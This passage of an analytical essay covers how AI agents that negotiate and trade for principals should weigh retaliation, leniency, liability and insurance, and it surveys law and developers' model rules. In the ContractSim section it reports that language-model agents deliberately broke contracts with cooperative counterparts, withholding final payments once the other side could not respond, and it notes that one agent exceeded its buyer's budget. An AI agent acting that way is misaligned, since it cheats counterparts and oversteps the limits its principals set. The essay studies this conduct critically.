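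| Words (carrier, warehouse) | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Warehouse concedes and carrier pays it 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Warehouse concedes and carrier pays it 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Warehouse concedes and carrier pays it 4 |

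Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. This does not change which choices are best for a player, so each agent should write down the move it would have made in the original game. A player who expected 5 still expects 5, nobody does worse in any row, and the collision becomes much less harmful.

Without the option to concede, this method fails. Three of the four outcomes in ordinary Chicken already share the largest available total of 6, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that outside bettors can solve this problem in almost any game where the total payoff varies. Suppose the two players sell an investor a contract for 1 point, which they split. If both write "dare", they actually swerve and then pay the investor 12 points each. Each player gets 3 − 12 + 0.5 = −8.5, and every other payoff also rises by half a point. The players never collide,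 and the investor profits on average if the chance of two dares is above 1 in 24. The investor would also profit from provoking the two agents, so the agents would have to keep the investor out of their negotiations.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé use renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each principal submits a program that first works out what the default programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with an outcome at least as good for both principals. If either program doesn't allow renegotiation, the default result stands. An agent can therefore offer to renegotiate without conceding more to counterparts that refuse.

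All these schemes need binding commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relaxes this requirement to commitments that others can verify after the fact. A third party may also make the improvement for the players. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) examines how someone with a stake in the outcome can choose a safer game for others without predicting how they will play it. For example, the operator of a trading platform for agents could choose the platform's rules this way.

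Safe Pareto improvements that rescale payoffs also assume that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the scale of the payoffs. Han and colleagues found that current language models often don't. If the agents in the table above dared more often because the collision payoff was −2 instead of −9, the agreement could leave them worse off. A principal would have to test its agent in both versions of the game before relying on the agreement.

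Where these methods work, they reduce the amount of exploitation a principal should accept. In the background section's example, the carrier could afford to lose $30,000 a year to theft because leniency made a $3 million conflict one percentage point less likely. If a harmless substitute target cut the loss from that conflict to $300,000, the limit would fall to $3,000, and the carrier could use a firmer agent. The lower limit applies only to conflicts the substitute covers. A feud that starts with a misread backup would still cause the full loss, so the agent should stay as forgiving as before when it might be responding to a false alarm.

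## Who pays for an agent's forbearance, and who may decide on it

The calculations so far have mostly counted the carrier's own losses. But a theft or a feud also affects people outside the carrier, who have no control over its agent. The result of the threshold rule for a single incident, for instance, depends on whose losses are included in the cost of a conflict.

The agent's choice affects four groups:

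- The agent's principal, here the carrier, loses what the thief takes and bears part of the cost of any feud.
- The counterpart's principal, the warehouse company, also loses in a feud. It may have ordered the theft or know nothing about it.
- Bystanders have no part in the dispute. A clinic may be waiting for medicine that is in one of the carrier's vans.
- Later victims are those whom an exploiter goes on to rob because nobody stopped it.

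### When loyalty leads to too much retaliation

Suppose a feud would cost $3 million in total, as in the background section. The carrier would lose only $600,000 of that, the warehouse company $900,000, and clinics and shops waiting for deliveries $1.5 million. A lenient policy lowers the yearly chance of a feud from 2% to 1%, but it lets the thief take $15,000 a year from the carrier and $5,000 from other companies. The table shows each group's expected loss per year.

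| | Firm agent | Lenient agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier** | $12,000 | $21,000 |
| **Warehouse company** | $18,000 | $9,000 |
| **Bystanders** | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| **Later victims** | $0 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | $60,000 | $50,000 |

A loyal agent looks only at the first row and chooses the firm policy. This saves the carrier $9,000 a year and adds $19,000 to everyone else's losses. Because the carrier bears only a fifth of the cost of a feud, it tolerates at most $6,000 of theft a year, instead of the $30,000 calculated earlier.

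If the thief went on to take more than $15,000 a year from other companies, the firm policy would instead have the lower total. But the carrier can also protect those companies by warning them and going to the police, as Hugging Face did, with much less risk of a feud than if it retaliated.

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and choose too much leniency, because it doesn't bear its customers' losses. Suppose a lenient default costs each of 10,000 customers $200 a year, or $2 million in total, and prevents one serious feud a year. The feud would have cost the people involved $1 million and the developer $500,000 in lawsuits and lost sales. Leniency therefore costs $2 million to save $1.5 million, but the developer still comes out $500,000 ahead because its customers bear the whole cost. It would choose differently only if customers noticed their losses and switched to another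 agent.

### Agents that bargain for people

Customers may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. A Claude model interviewed each employee about what they wanted, and their agent bargained with the other agents without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods afterward.

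Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest at the time. The median price in the market was $12, and Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

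The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so a customer who wants a less generous agent may not be able to get one by asking. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and a market of strangers might have shown larger gaps.

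Weaker agents also lost money for their principals in an experiment with older models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. Compared with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, sellers with weak agents received 9.5% less on average, and buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more. One small Qwen model exceeded its buyer's budget in nearly 12% of cases. Buyers' agents bargained less when they had more to spend, although they all had instructions to get the lowest possible price.

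A 2% loss matters more when millions of agents run on the same model. If ten million households each spent $5,000 a year through such an agent, they would overpay by $1 billion in total but only $100 each, too little for most to notice or sue over. Zhu and colleagues expect such losses to fall on consumers who use small models on their own devices to bargain with merchants that run large ones. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that stronger models consistently got higher payoffs than weaker ones in bargaining games.

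A more capable agent does not always get its principal a better deal, though. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 acted as the buyer and left the seller $2,823 of the gains on average. The older, weaker GPT-4o mini left the seller only $1,699, but it reached agreement less reliably. A company that depends on a supplier might gladly pay more for a dependable deal, but it should make that choice itself.

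*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) warns that people may bargain harder once they realise they are facing models that concede easily. Generosity that cost an agent's principals 2% in an early test could then cost them much more.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It suggests that a solution is unlikely to be easy. Credentials would do little for a household that has to buy from a large company, because the company would still have the better agent. A good basic service would help that household more.

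### Breaking contracts for the principal's benefit

Agents can also serve their principals at the expense of a counterpart that has done nothing wrong. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested three recent models with a simulation called ContractSim. In its main setting, a customer and a caterer have an eleven-week contract, with payments in some weeks and deliveries in the others. Ingredients can spoil, get lost or change in price, and nobody enforces the contract.

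The researchers gave the models 180 ready-made contracts and paired the models with rule-based counterparts. A cooperative counterpart kept to the contract until the model broke it and then stopped dealing with the model. An exploitative counterpart never paid or delivered anything.

When told only to maximise utility, the models broke contracts with cooperative counterparts in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived, when the caterer could no longer respond. By breaking contracts, it earned about 6.5% more than a rule-based customer that kept them.

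The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done partly by a language model, classified 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' breaches as deliberate.

The rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the instructions forbade the models to break the contract first or gave them incentives to comply, such as the prospect of future dealings. A rule-based supplier that always tried to comply still failed in 2.8% of games, so 2.8% may be close to the lowest possible rate.

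The improvement left the principals worse off. With both the prohibition and the incentives, the customers' utility fell towards that of a customer that keeps its word. Most of what they lost had come from cheating the caterer, so their loss is a poor argument against the prohibition. Suppliers did much worse than the rule-based supplier, which also kept its contracts, so they lost more than honesty required. A developer who adds such an instruction should therefore check whether the agent still runs the business well.

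When an exploitative counterpart broke the contract first, the models responded in kind in 89.5% to 100% of games, though some were slow to do so. In the caterer role, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 units of profit, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 11.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost none.

Sajja and Zimmermann conclude that an economy of AI agents will need institutional incentives, because people may want their agents to break contracts for extra profit. An instruction to keep contracts works only if the agent's principal or developer chooses to give it, but most of the benefit goes to the other party to the contract.

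### Forgiving on someone else's behalf

Forgiveness is normally up to the victim. If the carrier's agent tells the warehouse company that it owes nothing for the stolen records, the agent gives away a claim that belongs to the carrier. If the agent only refrains from counter-attacking, the carrier can still demand compensation or sue. Holding back therefore requires less authority than forgiving a debt, as long as the agent keeps the evidence and promptly tells the carrier what happened.

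The carrier may not be able to forgive the whole loss either. Some of the copied records may contain the names and addresses of its customers, who have their own claims to compensation, and the carrier can give up only its own claim.

Lawyers are the clearest example of why an agent should be loyal to its principal. Under the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, the client decides whether to settle a case. A lawyer who accepted a poor settlement to stay on good terms with the other side would betray the client, even if everyone else benefited from one less lawsuit. An AI agent that secretly spends its principal's money to keep the peace for others betrays its principal in much the same way. If people found out, many would switch to more ruthless agents, and there might be more conflict than before.

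Loyalty has limits, however, because a principal cannot give its agent rights that the principal doesn't have. The carrier has no right to hold up a clinic's medicine to recover $15,000, so it can't authorise its agent to do so. It is fairer for the carrier to bear the loss, because it chose to deploy the agent, profits from it and can insure itself, while the clinic never agreed to bear the risk of a feud.

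This argument cannot justify forbidding every risk to outsiders. Anyone who drives a car puts others at some risk without their consent, and an agent that could never do the same would be almost useless. A more workable test compares the harm a response prevents with the harm it risks for people who had no say. The firm policy in the table fails this test because it saves the carrier $9,000 by adding $19,000 to other people's expected losses.

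The argument is also weaker when the principal had little choice. A tenant whose landlord accepts repair requests only through a particular agent did not choose that agent and may be unable to insure against its mistakes. An agent should have less freedom to give up the tenant's money than to give up the carrier's.

American agency law offers a test for whether a principal has validly agreed to bear such losses. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a principal's consent can excuse otherwise disloyal conduct if the agent has disclosed the important facts and the consent covers either a specific act or a type of act the principal could expect in the ordinary course of business. A line in the terms of service saying the agent "may act cooperatively" would probably fail this test, while a clear notice that the agent may let up to $500 a year go unclaimed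 would come much closer to passing. The *Restatement* treats software as an instrument of the people who use it, so the duty to disclose would fall on the company that provides the agent.

### Loss limits, insurance, funds and liability

A loss limit disclosed to the principal lets it decide how much exploitation to accept. The carrier might let its agent overlook losses of up to $1,000 to any one counterpart and $6,000 a year in total. The limit has to be hidden from counterparts, because a thief who knows it will take that much. It is hard to keep secret when a developer sets the same limit for a million customers. Customers could set their own limits instead, or the agent could vary them at random.

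A loss limit protects the principal from its agent's generosity, but it doesn't protect bystanders. A carrier that considers only its own interests will set the limit at $6,000, no matter how much a feud would cost the clinics.

Liability would give the carrier a reason to consider bystanders. If the carrier had to compensate them for any feud, its expected loss in the example would be $42,000 a year with a firm agent and $36,000 with a lenient one, so it would choose leniency. If it split that liability equally with the warehouse company, the figures would be $27,000 and $28,500, and it would stay firm. An equal split leaves each company with too little reason to avoid a feud, though a court may think it is fair to both.

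Insurance can encourage either retaliation or leniency. If an insurer covered the carrier's own losses in a feud, retaliation would cost the carrier almost nothing. If the insurer instead covered theft above $5,000 a year, the carrier's expected loss with a lenient agent would fall from $21,000 to $11,000, which is less than the $12,000 it expects to lose with a firm one. The carrier would then choose the lenient agent, and it would still have a reason to guard its passwords because it would bear the first $5,000 of theft itself.

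An insurer that covered only theft would want a firmer agent, because it would pay for the thefts and save nothing when leniency prevented a feud. An insurer that also covered the carrier's losses in a feud and the bystanders' claims would expect to pay $36,000 a year with a lenient agent and $42,000 with a firm one, so it could offer a lower premium to carriers with lenient agents.

Those who benefit from leniency could also pay for it through a compensation fund. In the example, leniency saves the warehouse company and the bystanders $24,000 a year, which would cover the carrier's extra $9,000 and the later victims' $5,000 and leave $10,000. A trading platform could collect the money through a small fee on each deal. The platform would need good evidence before paying, because two dishonest members could stage a theft and split the compensation.

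Such a fund requires someone who can make the members pay. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who governs the agents. If one organisation governs all of them, it can choose the policy with the lowest total loss. If several organisations share a platform with agreed rules, those rules can include a fund. On the open internet there is no central authority, so bystanders would have to rely on the courts or on public compensation.

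The law covers only some of these losses. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. But only individuals can claim under it, mainly for injuries and for damage to private property or data. A patient injured because a defective agent delayed their medicine might have a claim, but a shop that lost a week's sales would not.

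Liability also deters too little when the harm exceeds what the responsible company could pay. A developer worth $1 billion can lose no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $1 billion one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages for smaller harms that carried a risk of an uninsurable disaster. The developer would then pay for some of that risk before any such disaster happened.

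If developers were liable only for conflicts, they would have even more reason to be lenient at their customers' expense. The developer in the earlier example would save $1.5 million a year through leniency, while its customers still paid $2 million for it. It would make the right choice only if it were liable for both the losses from conflict and its customers' losses from leniency.

### What an agent should do without instructions

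The principal will often have given no instructions about retaliation, so the developer has to choose a default. The default could be to forgive, to reciprocate, or to leave any retaliation to an authorised person.

An agent that forgives by default does no damage when it misreads an accident, but its principal pays for every real theft.

An agent that reciprocates limits these losses. ContractSim's cooperative counterparts reciprocate, but they never resume dealing after a breach. If a deployed agent did the same, one misread delivery could end a good contract. It would also need some forgiveness, within the limit on safe generosity worked out earlier.

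Leaving the decision to a person avoids many mistakes, but it is slow and can weaken deterrence, as the last section showed. It also works badly for minor disputes, because a manager who receives hundreds of requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

The best default therefore depends on the act. If a caterer hasn't delivered, its customer's agent can withhold the next payment, which mostly affects the two parties and is easy to reverse. Disabling the caterer's computers could harm other customers and be impossible to undo. A sensible default would let the agent protect its own systems, overlook small losses within the agreed limit, and suspend its own side of a deal. A person would decide whether to do anything that damages someone else's property.

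If a review costs $200 and a mistaken retaliation costs $100,000, reviews pay for themselves as long as they stop at least one mistake in every 500 requests. The reviewer's authority should match the possible loss. A shift manager who may approve a $1,000 refund shouldn't be able to approve an act that could start a $3 million feud.

### The ban on hacking back

In the United States, a company's managers can't authorise a counter-attack on an intruder's computer either. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access someone else's computer without authorisation. It exempts authorised work by law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no exception for victims of hacking. A company can block an intruder, collect evidence on its own network and call the police, but it can't break into the intruder's machine to delete the stolen files.

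The ban on private counter-attacks makes victims absorb losses partly to protect other people, and they get no compensation for holding back. Intruders often work through computers that belong to someone else, as in the Hugging Face break-in, so a victim that hits back may damage an innocent company's machines. A foreign government may also mistake a private counter-attack for an official one.

Some members of Congress have tried to relax the ban. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but neither version became law. The bill would have given victims a defence against prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt a continuing attack or monitor the attacker's methods. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first, and they could not have destroyed other people's data on the machine or intruded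 into an intermediary's computer. Anyone they harmed could still have sued them.

Supporters of such bills argue that the police catch few hackers and that victims can act faster. Both points matter more when AI agents can carry out an attack within minutes. But the bill wouldn't have helped the carrier much, because the carrier couldn't tell whether the warehouse company was the attacker or another victim. The bill might have protected a counter-intrusion against the attacker, but if the company was a victim, the carrier's agent would have been breaking into an intermediary.

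An older approach would give the government more control over private retaliation. In 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president issue letters of marque against cybercriminals. Governments once issued these letters to let private ships legally seize enemy vessels. The shipowners usually had to post a bond, which could compensate victims of an unlawful seizure. A similar bond for AI agents would guarantee some money for bystanders, but it would not stop a mistaken counter-attack from starting a feud.

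A ban on hitting back is the better default for AI agents, because many copies of one model could repeat the same mistaken counter-attack before anyone noticed. But the ban leaves later victims exposed if the police do nothing, so a government that imposes it has a stronger duty to investigate reported attacks, and perhaps to compensate the victims.

### Developers' rules for their models

Developers have begun to publish rules that bear on these choices. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss Claude negotiating for one person with another person's agent, which may itself be a copy of Claude. They want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude should also be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and it may treat hostile ones with suspicion.

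This is close to the position of an honest lawyer. It permits wariness, which is much milder than retaliation, but it does not settle how much of a person's money Claude may give up to avoid conflict. Training doesn't guarantee this kind of honesty. As the supplier in ContractSim, Claude Opus 5 broke 42% of its contracts with cooperative customers. In one game, it delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then deliberately stopped.

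Microsoft has put more emphasis on human control in Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code will guide the company's models from 2027. Models would have to accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. An agent that followed such a code would let a thief escape if it could stop the thief only by breaking a rule.

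OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also favours caution. When two of its highest-level rules conflict, a model should do nothing, and it should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. These rules suit the carrier's agent when it may have misread a backup, but are less suitable when a thief is about to lock the carrier out of its own network.

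The *Model Spec* also ranks the people whose instructions a model should follow: OpenAI first, then developers who build products on its models, then users. Suppose the maker of a shopping app tells its agent to settle disputes quickly, and a user wants the agent to hold out for a full refund. Unless a higher rule forbids it, the agent should follow the app maker's instruction, although the user pays for the concession. Askell and colleagues also generally place businesses above users, but reserve some protections for users that businesses can't override. It would be useful to add a limit on how much of a user's money an agent may give up without asking.
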